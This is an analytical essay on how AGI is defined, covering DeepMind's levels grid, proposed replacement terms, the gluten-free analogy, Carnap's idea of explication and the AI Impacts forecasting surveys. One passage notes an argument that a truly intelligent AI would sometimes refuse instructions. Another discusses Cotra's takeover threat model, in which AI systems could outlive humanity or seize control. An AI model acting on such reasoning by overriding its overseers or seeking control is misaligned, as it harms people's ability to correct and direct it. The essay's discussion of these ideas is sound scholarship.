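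Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence also gives more weight to simpler environments. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that with such weights, some learners do better than others.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems are not a reason to treat all problems as equally likely, but warns that rejecting this assumption does not show which algorithm to use. A scientist who always picks the method that did best on held-out data and one who always picks the worst do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so anyone who prefers the first scientist is assuming something about the world. The case for general-purpose learning therefore depends on evidence about which patterns the world contains. The theorems don't establish whether one machine could do the tasks that people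 do.

### An economy that keeps changing

Togelius makes a better argument against a narrower definition, the most defensible he can devise. Under this definition, an AGI could do perhaps 90 per cent of economically important non-physical tasks with little instruction, and would compete with an average professional on speed, cost and quality. This specifies most of what OpenAI's charter leaves vague.

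His objection is that technology changes which tasks are economically important. Monks copied manuscripts until the printing press took over, and desktop publishing put typesetters out of work. He says the definition, read literally, implies that civilization has already reached AGI several times. This goes too far, because no single machine has ever done 90 per cent of an era's non-physical work. But the changing list of tasks is a real problem. If the list is updated every year, people will keep moving to work that machines do badly, and a system might never qualify even if it could do everything that office workers did in 2025. If the definition covers all future tasks as well, nobody could test it without waiting for decades.

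Togelius considers fixing the list of tasks at January 2025 but rejects the resulting definition as too ephemeral, since AGI would mean something else the next year. The meaning would change only if people kept changing the date. A fixed list of tasks would provide a stable test, just as a fixed basket of goods lets economists track prices. However, passing the test would matter less the longer it took.

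The criticism in Togelius's title doesn't depend on any of this. A speaker who predicts AGI by a certain date may have in mind a language model that writes very good Python, while some listeners picture robots and others a being with godlike powers. The term also suggests a single event that divides history in two, and Togelius thinks that people who believe in such an event should argue for it openly. He asks writers to replace "AGI" with something more precise whenever they would use it in an argument. Legg, who proposed the term, also accepts that it is very hard to define, but Togelius says they disagree about whether that is a reason to drop it.

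### Is human intelligence general?

Melanie Mitchell (2024), who studies cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, questions how general human intelligence is. She writes in Science that most cognitive scientists would agree that intelligence is a complex mixture of general and specialized abilities, most of which suit a particular evolutionary niche, rather than a quantity on a single scale. Human intelligence also depends on having a body, emotions and other people to learn from. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *'Artificial General Intelligence' Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), she said that people have "very specific kinds of intelligence" that work in their own environments but not everywhere.

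This is a strong objection to treating intelligence as one number, and to expecting that an AGI could quickly make itself a thousand times more intelligent. It is weaker against definitions that list abilities. Togelius calls human abilities a "motley bunch" and notes that even a raven or a Commodore 64 beats us at some things, but a machine could still match people at every human ability. Such a machine would be better described as "human-level" than "general", but the concept would be coherent.

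Bowen Xu, a doctoral student who works on AGI, translated Mitchell's article into Chinese and published it with a reply in Mitchell and Xu (2024), *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*. He concedes that the field lacks a clear definition, but says that when most researchers were building special-purpose programs, "general" clearly meant that a system did not depend on one domain. Such a system may need specialized knowledge for each problem, as people do, but its way of learning stays the same. Defining AGI by how a system learns answers the charge of incoherence, but again raises the problem of measuring how well it learns.

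Mitchell also predicted in January 2025 that companies and others would try to "redefine [AGI] into existence". She had already seen the goal narrow from any work a man can do, which the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected of machines in 1965, to "cognitive tasks".

### Clear from afar, vague up close

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term AGI was once useful but no longer is. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud", meaning a range of related ideas with no single one at the centre. This vagueness was harmless in the early 2000s, when no AI system came close to any of those ideas and "AGI" simply meant something beyond programs that read zip codes or filtered spam.

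Some systems now meet one person's definition of AGI while falling far short of another's, and years could pass before a system meets both. This is because AI has advanced unevenly. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. If AI had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, a system that matched people at learning would have matched them at paid work at about the same time. Toner describes three people who believe they are discussing the same thing, although one means o3 with tools, another an AI that could run civilization alone, and the third a conscious copy of the human brain.

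She argues that the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT turned out to be clearly general but clearly below human level. Her argument is more persuasive than the claim that the term is incoherent, because it explains why careful people once found the word helpful. It also leads to a testable prediction that talk of "when we reach AGI" will sound outdated in ten years.

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended the idea of AGI by comparing it to "the Bay Area", which is a clear destination from Los Angeles but a vague one on arrival. A driver can set off north without knowing whether to stop in Oakland or San Jose, and only someone nearly there has to care whether Santa Cruz counts. Growing dispute about what counts as AGI may therefore mean that it is getting close, and does not show that the term never referred to anything.

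The comparison refutes the claim that today's disagreements show "AGI" was always an empty term, but it doesn't refute Toner, who makes much the same point about distance. Just as a driver who has reached the Bay Area needs an address, people deciding what to do about current systems need a more exact term.

The comparison also leaves open whether the definitions of AGI are as close together as the towns around San Francisco Bay. Someone who gets off in the wrong town can usually reach the right one within a couple of hours. But a system that outperforms most office workers and one that learns as people do, or can fix a roof, might arrive many years apart, and one might arrive without the other ever following. Nothing in the comparison shows whether anything important would happen when AGI is reached.

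### Values inside the definitions

Some critics object less to the term's vagueness than to the way people settle it. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes something and evaluates it at once. "Healthy" is another example. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to say that it is worth having, so a definition of AGI includes a view about which abilities are worth having in a machine. They sort existing definitions by the choices their authors made, including these:

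| Choice | One answer | A different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Economic value | OpenAI's charter and Nilsson's test count paid work | Morris and colleagues also count what people value for other reasons |
| Physical tasks | The coffee test requires them | Morris and colleagues leave them out |
| Inner processes | Searle's "strong AI" requires a mind | Morris and colleagues look only at results |
| Generality | Goertzel makes it central | The philosopher Nick Bostrom doesn't require it |
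| Unit of comparison | Chollet tests one system at a time | Bostrom also compares machines with humanity's combined ability |
| Goals | Legg and Hutter measure success at whatever goals are given | Intelligence could include judging which goals are worth pursuing |

The row on goals shows how much can depend on a definition. If intelligence is only skill at reaching given goals, a perfectly obedient machine can be as intelligent as any other. If it also includes judging goals, a machine that never questions its instructions is missing part of intelligence, and developers who want AGI would have to build a machine that sometimes refuses instructions. The choice of tests also involves values. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that language models already had the "most important parts" of AGI, they implied that arithmetic and sticking to facts, which those models did poorly, mattered less.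 According to *Unsocial Intelligence*, they did not explain why.

*Levels of AGI* looks more neutral because it offers a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but these purposes may call for different scales. A risk scale has to reflect which risks matter most, so people who worry about extinction would design it differently from people who worry about harm that AI already does. Morris and colleagues also rejected Suleyman's money-making test partly for safety reasons, which are sensible but irrelevant to whether the test measures general ability.

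Value judgements in the definition of AGI don't make it untestable. A government's poverty line reflects a judgement about what people need, and statisticians can still count who falls below it. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors say that value-laden choices are not a flaw. Their argument supports stating those choices openly and letting more people help make them, which doesn't require dropping the term.

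A larger group argues for a bigger change. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, say that AGI makes six existing problems in the field worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use one word and assume that they share a goal.
- Bad science: vague aims lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
- Presumed neutrality: researchers treat political and ethical questions as technical ones.
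- Goal lottery: luck or money decides which goals researchers pursue, whatever the goals' merits.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Exclusion: the people AI affects, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals.

"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" argues that researchers should pursue many specific goals and include more people in choosing them. The paper concedes that a better definition of AGI could fix the problems it describes. Its main response is that people embrace AGI because they want a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the words "general" and "intelligence" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them.

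Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument is weakest where they claim that pursuing AGI makes problems in AI research worse. They acknowledge that chasing benchmark scores and leaving out affected people are problems in much of the field, and they don't compare projects that aim at AGI with similar ones that don't. If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is no more specific than AGI and at least as disputed. They hope that democratic deliberation could settle what it means, but the same process could be used to settle what AGI means.

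### A milestone without consequences

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think very little would follow even if everyone agreed on a precise definition of AGI and a system met it. *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked once it had exploded and changed world politics at once. They argue that the arrival of AGI would be neither obvious nor immediately consequential.

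They argue that a technology affects the economy only as people adopt it. Firms have to build products, train workers and reorganize, which took decades for electricity and computers. On safety, they distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. A very capable system without access to money, machines or the internet has little power. They conclude that no level of capability marks the point at which people lose control.

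This also explains why the definitions multiply. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but a definition has to describe the system, and the link between the two is loose. Narayanan and Kapoor find a flaw in each of the usual approaches:

- Definitions based on effects, such as OpenAI's, describe the state of the world. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it experiment on people, which no laboratory test of the system can reveal.
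- Definitions based on what happens inside a system are hard to apply because nobody knows how to observe understanding.
- Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to raise the scores without making the systems more useful.

The argument depends on how quickly AI is adopted. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of having capable enough systems, because it is lightly regulated and already eager to do so. If she is right, crossing a capability threshold could soon have large effects, at least in that industry. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about AI that speeds up its own development, and they recommend early-warning systems for it. But they argue that AGI definitions do not track this risk, since a system could be AGI without being able to improve itself, or the reverse. That is a good reason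 to watch for self-improvement directly, but other milestones could still matter.

### Three replacements

Toner advises naming the change one expects and saying what will trigger it. The best-known replacements do this in different ways, and each is easier to test than AGI in some respects.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't mention human abilities, so it avoids questions about percentiles and reference populations, and a collection of narrow systems could qualify. Economists and historians could use records of output, work and population to judge whether such a transition had happened, but they might have to wait a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor note that growth during the Industrial Revolution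 averaged less than 3 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, an economy takes about 23 years to double, so someone watching growth alone might not recognize the transition until it was well under way.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids "AGI" and writes of "powerful AI". In 2024 he described it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems, write very good novels and build difficult software from scratch. Its working conditions let it act on the internet, direct experiments and give instructions to people. Testers could check much of this as soon as a model came out. Mathematicians can verify a proof, though no comparable procedure exists for a very good novel. But jaggedness is a problem for a list of abilities, because a system may be able to prove unsolved theorems long before it can write such a novel. Narayanan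 and Kapoor add that the description mixes capability with power, because the people who run an AI decide whether it may order materials.

In January 2026, Cotra proposed the concept of a "self-sufficient AI population", a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz for silicon, manufacture chips and eventually invent new technology as resources ran out. She thinks such a population could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

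Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it could survive alone would also destroy itself, so self-sufficiency is a condition for that kind of takeover. She also thinks that people stop paying attention when they read phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks", and that such phrases let them agree without meaning the same thing. In her view, the most reliable way to describe an extreme ability is to state the consequence that made someone want to forecast it. Someone who says that AGI is already here may find her ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI absurd, so the milestone reveals a disagreement that the term "AGI" hides.

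Nobody can run Cotra's test, but investigators could go through the chain of production and check whether each step still needs people. The result depends on how widely companies have deployed AI as well as on what it can do, which Cotra considers an advantage. The milestone would be a poor guide to some other dangers because, as she says, AI systems might take control while they still relied on people for physical work.

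### Do the replacements drift too?

"AGI" was itself a replacement, chosen over "real AI" and "strong AI", so there is reason to expect that its successors will be replaced too. Toner suggests "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, but admits that this term is also vague and just refers to something further off. A commenter on her post said misleading definitions of it were already appearing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find that "superintelligence" and "human-level AI" attract the same disputes as AGI.

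Definitional drift happens when a word comes to cover something different but people keep drawing the same conclusions from it. "Transformative" and "powerful" are especially prone to this because they are ordinary adjectives. A company could call a profitable product transformative without claiming that it would cause anything like an industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor refer to "transformative AI" in their conclusion without defining it, and the timeline *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* applies Amodei's phrase "powerful AI" to decades of definitions he had nothing to do with.

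AI companies also have money and prestige at stake. AI Snake Oil points out that they have promised AGI and have strong incentives to declare that some system is AGI. Any replacement term that investors came to care about would create the same incentive, so a new term alone may only delay the problem.

The definition of a self-sufficient population is harder to loosen, because the condition that every human has died leaves little room for interpretation. Even so, Cotra expects a period when robots and AI do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without them.

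## Whether adding levels changes what counts as AGI

Adding levels can change what AGI means even if the term stays in use. DeepMind's grid puts an adjective in front of the term, so ChatGPT becomes an "Emerging AGI" and a better system would be a "Competent AGI". Defenders of the grid say this describes in finer detail what already counted as AGI. Critics say it gives the name to systems that never deserved it. Each side is right about part of the grid, and how large a part depends on where the threshold for AGI was before the grid added levels.

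### Dividing a category or enlarging it

The scope of a definition is the set of systems, actual or possible, that it counts as AGI. Suppose a definition requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most tasks. Sorting the systems that qualify by the highest percentile they reach (50th, 90th or 99th) refines the definition without changing its scope, because each of them falls into exactly one level and no other systems are added.

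If the same person then adds a class for systems that only match unskilled people, and calls those AGI too, the scope has widened. A reader can check for this by comparing A with the set of all systems that the new scheme calls AGI, whatever adjective it attaches.

Lowering only the required percentile, p, or the coverage, c, can add systems to the scope but not remove any, and raising either has the opposite effect. Changing the tasks, T, or the reference population, H, can add some systems and remove others. For example, leaving out physical tasks lets in software that can't do them, but it may also exclude a robot that met the required coverage by cleaning and carrying.

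A change in the required percentile (p) is usually easy to spot because it alters a number or a label, but a change in the human comparison group (H) can leave every number the same. A company could keep "90th percentile" on its product page while switching the comparison from professional translators to all adults, which would make the claim much easier to satisfy. The share of tasks covered can also change without being noticed if the definition only says "most".

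### The grid row by row

Morris and colleagues placed Legg's definition at Level 2, OpenAI's charter at Level 4, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at Level 1. If these matches are right, how the grid changes what counts as AGI depends on which definition a person starts with.

| Row and name for general systems | If AGI began at Level 2 | If AGI began at Level 4 | If AGI began at Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
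| 1: Emerging AGI | Added | Added | Already in |
| 2: Competent AGI | Already in | Added | Already in |
| 3: Expert AGI | Already in | Added | Already in |
| 4: Exceptional AGI | Already in | Already in | Already in |
| 5: Artificial superintelligence | In, under another name | In, under another name | In, under another name |

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can therefore accept the whole grid as a refinement. For someone who shares Legg's idea of AGI, the grid applies the term to one row that they would not count as AGI. For someone who reads the charter as DeepMind does, there are three such rows. "Emerging AGI" matters most in practice because it was the only row with real products in 2023.

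Renaming a level does not always change what it covers. When Level 4 was renamed from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", the threshold stayed at the 99th percentile and no system changed level. A badly chosen name can also stretch a term to cover higher levels of ability. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* criticizes a "human-level" scale on these grounds, because its top stages go beyond any human.

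Calling a system "Emerging AGI" may also not mean that it is AGI. An emerging economy is already an economy, but a prospective tenant is not yet a tenant, and "emerging" could work either way here. The paper supports both readings. Its abstract says it classifies AGI models "and their precursors", and the caption to the grid describes systems "on the path to AGI", which suggests that ChatGPT is a precursor. But the paper also refers to declaring a system "a General AI at that Level", and it places in the bottom row a definition under which AGI has already arrived, which would be odd if that row were only for precursors.

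The paper's opening sentence describes AGI as a system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks", without specifying which human. The standard for Level 1, Emerging AGI, is an unskilled human. If the opening sentence also means an unskilled human, Emerging AGI satisfies it, and including that level doesn't widen the definition. If the sentence means someone with the relevant skill, a Level 1 system falls well short.

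Morris and colleagues have a good defence against the charge that their levels widen the definition of AGI, because they print the standard for each level beside its name. They state that Competent AGI "best corresponds to many prior conceptions of AGI" and mark it "not yet achieved", so readers of the table can see that AGI in the usual sense did not exist when it was written. They also ask developers to publish each model's mixture of levels in its documentation, so that readers don't have to rely on a single label. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Morris says that people appreciate having "a very practical, empirical definition". The grid is practical because it ties each grade to what people can do, but it will be less empirical than she suggests until somebody builds the benchmark.

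The defence works for a reader who has the table to hand, but it doesn't explain why Level 1 needed the term AGI. The grid uses other names at both ends, "General Non-AI" for Level 0 and "Artificial Superintelligence" for Level 5, and the paper also calls ChatGPT's class "Level 1 General AI" in the text. That phrase gives the same information and is less likely to mislead.

### One machine under several rules

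A hypothetical system shows how much a rating depends on choices omitted from its label. Suppose testers compare the system with skilled adults on ten types of task, and it scores at the 99th, 97th, 95th, 90th, 80th, 60th, 55th, 40th, 20th and 5th percentiles. The mean is 64.1.

| Rule for calling a system AGI | Required | Achieved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean percentile at or above the median | 50 | 64.1 | Pass |
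| Median on most tasks | 6 of 10 | 7 | Pass |
| 90th percentile on most tasks | 6 of 10 | 4 | Fail |
| Median on nine tasks in ten | 9 of 10 | 7 | Fail |
| Median on all tasks | 10 of 10 | 7 | Fail |

The system's level also depends on the share of tasks the rule requires. It would be Expert if the rule required four tasks in ten, Competent if it required six, and far below Competent if it required nine.

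Morris and colleagues' wording ranges from "most" tasks to "a very high percentage" of them, so this machine is Competent under the first wording but not the second. A company could quote whichever wording suited it without misreporting any scores.

The choice of people can change the result even more. Let s be the share of all adults who have the skill that a task needs, and let q be the system's percentile among them. If the system also beats everyone who lacks the skill, its percentile among all adults is:

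P = 100 × (1 − s) + s × q

Suppose that one adult in ten has each skill, so s = 0.1. The system's worst score, 5, becomes 90 + 0.5 = 90.5, and its best becomes 99.9. It is then at or above the 90th percentile on all ten tasks, a stricter standard than any rule in the table, although about 95% of practitioners still do better on its worst task. Even if half of all adults had each skill, the lowest score would be 52.5, and the system would pass "median on all tasks".

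DeepMind's own researchers openly made a change of this kind in their 2026 framework. It didn't widen what counts as AGI, because the framework awards no levels. But anyone who looked up one of the framework's percentiles in the 2023 grid would be widening what counts as AGI, probably without noticing.

### Gluten-free bread

In May 2025, a forum user named voidspark described OpenAI's models as "a rudimentary form of AGI" and cited DeepMind's levels in support. The comment was part of *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025), a thread about the company's plan to change its corporate structure. One reply, which appears in a copy of the thread titled *Can some business person give us a summary on PBCs*, objected to the idea of "Emerging AGI" by comparing it to calling the Space Shuttle an emerging interstellar spacecraft when it is just a spacecraft.

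When the levels were defended as a refinement, a commenter objected that they were "bringing something out of scope into the definition", and compared them to labels for bread. Distinguishing a gluten-free bagel from gluten-free sliced bread refines the gluten-free category, but ordinary bread contains gluten, so calling it "almost gluten free" doesn't put it in that category. On this view, ChatGPT was outside AGI to begin with, and the label "emerging" doesn't bring it in. The reply was that the analogy fails because a food is either gluten-free or not, while AGI systems can have degrees of capability.

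Food law is less binary than either side assumed. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2013 rule allows the label "gluten-free" on a food if any unavoidable gluten in it stays below 20 parts per million. The European Union's 2014 regulation allows the label at up to 20 parts per million. It also has a second label, "very low gluten", for foods with up to 100 parts per million whose makers have treated wheat, rye, barley or oats to reduce the gluten.

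These limits protect people with coeliac disease, whose immune systems react to gluten and damage the gut. In a trial that Carlo Catassi and colleagues published in 2007, patients who took 50 milligrams of gluten a day for three months showed signs of this damage. A person would have to eat 2.5 kilograms of bread a day to take in that much gluten at 20 parts per million, but only half a kilogram at 100 parts per million.

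"Free means free" is wrong as an account of the gluten-free label, which allows a trace of gluten. But the rules support the commenter's case in another way. European regulators created a separate grade for foods that don't meet the threshold and called it "very low gluten", a name that can't be shortened to "gluten-free" the way "emerging AGI" can be shortened to "AGI".

The analogy doesn't extend to measurement. For most loaves, a laboratory can measure gluten with antibodies and determine from a single number whether the bread meets the limit. Fermentation breaks the protein into pieces that the standard tests can't measure reliably, so in 2020 the FDA made producers of fermented foods keep records showing that the ingredients met the limit before fermentation. No laboratory can test for AGI in the same way, because the grid has no agreed benchmark.

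Gluten labels also have one main purpose, which regulators can use to decide where to set the limit. Morris and colleagues list several uses for the concept of AGI: setting goals, making predictions and identifying risks. A company choosing a long-term goal may want a very high threshold, while an official worried about misuse needs to act at a much lower one. These different needs are an argument for levels that the bread analogy doesn't answer.

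The analogy's most serious weakness is that it assumes the older scope of AGI excluded ChatGPT, which is the point in dispute. Everyone agreed that wheat bread contains gluten before the commenter mentioned it, but there was no such agreement that ChatGPT fell outside AGI, and two well-known researchers had argued that it qualified. The example clarifies what widening is, but the exclusion still has to be shown separately.

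### Full, tall and wet

One commenter in the same thread tried to show this from the word "general", quoting a definition that requires competence across "the full spectrum" of demanding mental tasks and arguing that "Full and not full are binary." In a 2005 article on scales, the linguists Christopher Kennedy and Louise McNally distinguished relative adjectives such as "tall" from absolute ones such as "full" and "wet".

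- "Tall" needs a comparison group. A tall jockey may be a short basketball player.
- "Full" has its standard at the top of the scale. A half-full glass is not a full one.
- "Wet" has its standard at the bottom. Any water on the floor is enough to make it wet.

Much of the dispute about AGI comes from people using "general" in different ways. Hassabis takes it to mean close to the whole range of human abilities. For those who think that breadth alone makes ChatGPT an AGI, any substantial breadth is enough. In the grid, generality is more a matter of degree.

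Comparisons help distinguish these adjectives. If one floor is wetter than another, the first floor must be wet. If one glass is fuller than another, the second can't be full. But if one woman is taller than another, both may be tall or both may be short.

AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go, is more general than Deep Blue, yet hardly anyone would call it generally intelligent. "General" therefore differs from "wet", because anything wetter than something else is at least slightly wet. It also differs from "full", because two full glasses are equally full, while two people can both have general intelligence even if one has a wider range of abilities. "General" behaves like "tall", since someone can be taller than another person without being tall, and two tall people can differ in height. This supports the view that generality comes in degrees. A technical term can depart from ordinary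 grammar, but the commenter's argument was about the ordinary word.

A relative adjective means little until someone names the comparison group, and in the grid that group changes from unskilled people at Level 1 (Emerging) to adults who have the skill at Level 2 (Competent). Moving from Emerging to Competent therefore means being compared with a different group as well as meeting a higher standard. Similarly, a child could be both tall for her class and average for an adult, but those ratings would not be neighbouring points on one scale.

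Someone who treats AGI as an absolute term can still allow a system a few failures, just as a theatre manager may call the house full with two seats empty. But that allowance doesn't cover Level 1 (Emerging), because Morris and colleagues judged the models of 2023 to be at that level on most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that depended on factual accuracy.

### A sharper concept or a different subject

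If adding levels widens what counts as AGI, that isn't necessarily a mistake. Scientists change the scope of words on purpose. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described how they do this through "explication", which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for some purpose. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases. It should also be exact, fruitful (in science, this means it helps people state general laws) and as simple as those other demands allow.

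In Carnap's example, people used to count whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them. They accepted this departure from the older concept because the animals in the narrower class have much more in common, so zoologists can say more that is true of all of them.

Level 2 is a reasonable explication of AGI by these standards. It stays close to several earlier definitions and adds a percentile, although it can't be exact until someone settles the tasks and the coverage. Level 1 is less similar to what most people had meant by AGI, so it needs to be more fruitful to compensate. It might be, because Morris and colleagues link the consultant role, which they expect of Emerging systems, with over-trust and targeted manipulation. If such risks do cluster at Level 1, regulators have a reason to treat the systems at that level as a class, but not necessarily to call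 that class AGI. Carnap's zoologists avoided confusion by using a separate term, *Piscis*, for their new concept.

In 1963, the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication, which replaces an everyday concept with a scientific one, can change the subject. A physiology textbook, however exact, won't help a man who wishes he understood the human heart. Strawson thought that philosophers who make such replacements often leave the original problem unsolved.

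The objection also applies to AGI. A mother who asks whether AGI exists may want to know whether her daughter's chosen career will last. If someone tells her that it does exist, at Level 1, because chatbots match unskilled people on most tasks, the answer is precise but doesn't address her concern. Carnap's reply was that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that some jobs need a special tool. That is fair as long as people who use the specialized term know that it differs from the everyday one.

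Strawson's objection is weaker for AGI than for words like "knowledge" and "heart". People have talked about knowledge and the heart for thousands of years, but researchers only began using "AGI" around 2002 and never agreed on its meaning, so there is less of an original subject to abandon. People do, however, have expectations about AGI. In a reply to the forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a commenter argues that the term's historical associations matter much more than the literal meaning of "general", because people have spent years reading that AGI will kill everyone. The commenter reverses the post's title, saying that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans, since the dangers come from abilities that most humans lack.

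This overstates the case, because some risks, such as careless reliance on a chatbot, don't require such abilities. But it does identify what makes widening the term harmful. Extending it to weaker systems does little harm unless people still expect AGI to bring catastrophe or mass unemployment.

### What the public hears

The computer scientist Andrew Ng thinks the public's expectations usually won't change. In a letter to readers titled *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, he warns that even when someone proposes a reasonable scientific definition, many people won't know about it and will keep using the old one.

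Ng gives the example of a researcher who defines a robot as self-aware if it can recognize itself in a mirror. Engineers can build such a robot without much difficulty, but when journalists report that it is self-aware, readers imagine an inner life. According to Ng, this had happened about ten years earlier, when some reports presented a robot's success in a mirror test as conclusive proof that robots are self-aware. The robot had passed the test, but readers had no reason to suspect that "self-aware" meant only that.

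In 1818, a New York jury faced the same mismatch over Carnap's own example. It had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, because the law required fish oil to be inspected for a fee. Linnaeus had classified whales as mammals sixty years before, and a leading naturalist testified that whales were not fish, but the jury decided that they were. The historian D. Graham Burnett tells the story in *Trying Leviathan* (2007).

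Ng believes that most people, himself included, take AGI to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. He sees an obvious temptation: "The easiest way to achieve AGI might be to redefine what the term means!" He doesn't oppose all new definitions. A careful, widely accepted one could give the field a clear milestone. But wide agreement matters as much as care, and a research group can't create that agreement alone.

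Suppose a newspaper has an accurate headline: "DeepMind researchers class ChatGPT as 'Emerging AGI'". To save space, an editor cuts it to "DeepMind researchers class ChatGPT as AGI". The reporter then briefly explains the term. *agi (disambiguation)* describes the habit of inserting a phrase such as "AI better than humans at cognitive tasks". Readers are now told that DeepMind's researchers consider ChatGPT better than humans at cognitive tasks, which is close to the opposite of what the researchers wrote. Both edits are routine, and neither requires any intent to mislead.

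These headlines are invented, but people also drop qualifiers in real debates. Dean Ball's phrase was "infant AGI", and Planned Obsolescence gives his view as "basically AGI", although he may have made that stronger claim elsewhere.

*Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, a news item from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, reports the grid without this problem. It describes Bard, ChatGPT and Llama 2 as "general systems at Level 1", a phrase that can't be shortened to "AGI".

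In *Definitions have consequences*, the writer Trevor Klee argues that people use AGI to mean both a program that can do many different things and a sentient being with godlike powers, so they see progress towards the first and panic about the second. He compares such misunderstandings to redefining murder to include jaywalking. A jury might then sentence someone to life in prison, a punishment meant for murder in the old sense, and find out only later that he had jaywalked.

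Klee worries that loose use of the term "AGI" frightens people, while Todd worries that it reassures them. Both effects come from people keeping their old expectations of the term after its scope has changed.

Klee borrows his remedy from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that understanding an idea most clearly includes knowing its practical consequences. Before calling a system AGI, a speaker can list what listeners will conclude from the word and check whether each conclusion is true of the system. If listeners will conclude that the system can do most office jobs without supervision, calling the chatbots of 2023 AGI is misleading, even with the qualifier "emerging", because they could not do that. The check is harder to apply to Competent AGI because, according to Morris and colleagues, no public system had reached that level.

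## Forecasts, surveys and a contract that depend on the definition

People can argue indefinitely about what counts as "Emerging AGI" because nobody has to act on the answer. In a few cases, though, someone has to give an answer. Survey respondents name a year when they expect AGI, forecasting sites need a rule for closing their questions, and Microsoft and OpenAI needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived because they once made a licence depend on it.

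### Every task and every occupation

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It asked when machines would outperform people at everything, and put the question to different random groups in two forms. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the definitions:

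- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- Full automation of labour exists when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both groups had to ignore anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also had to consider when the machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted them.

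Respondents gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation a 50 per cent chance by 2116, and two earlier surveys had produced a similar gap. But if an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI.

| Year by which the combined forecast reaches 50% | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
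|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation (every occupation) | About 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | About 77 | 104 | 69 |

The 2016 date for full automation comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated and think of another that would be among the last to go. Some may have thought of physical work only because of the word "occupations". Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

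The occupations that respondents named are some evidence against the explanation about physical work. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. If the word "occupation" had mainly made people think of manual skill, more of them would probably have named roofers or plumbers. It seems more likely that when people picture a particular job, perhaps their own, they think of all the parts of it that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. AI Impacts could test this by asking about the same occupations before the HLMI question.

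The way the question is asked also affects the forecast, even when the definition stays the same. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely, while the other half gave its probability within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50 per cent. The first group put HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. The survey's date of 2047 therefore combines a forecast of about 2040 with one of about 2057.

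Only 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. In the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but people with unusual opinions may still have been keener to answer. A skewed sample could move both dates but can't easily explain the gap between them, because AI Impacts chose at random which of the two questions each respondent got.

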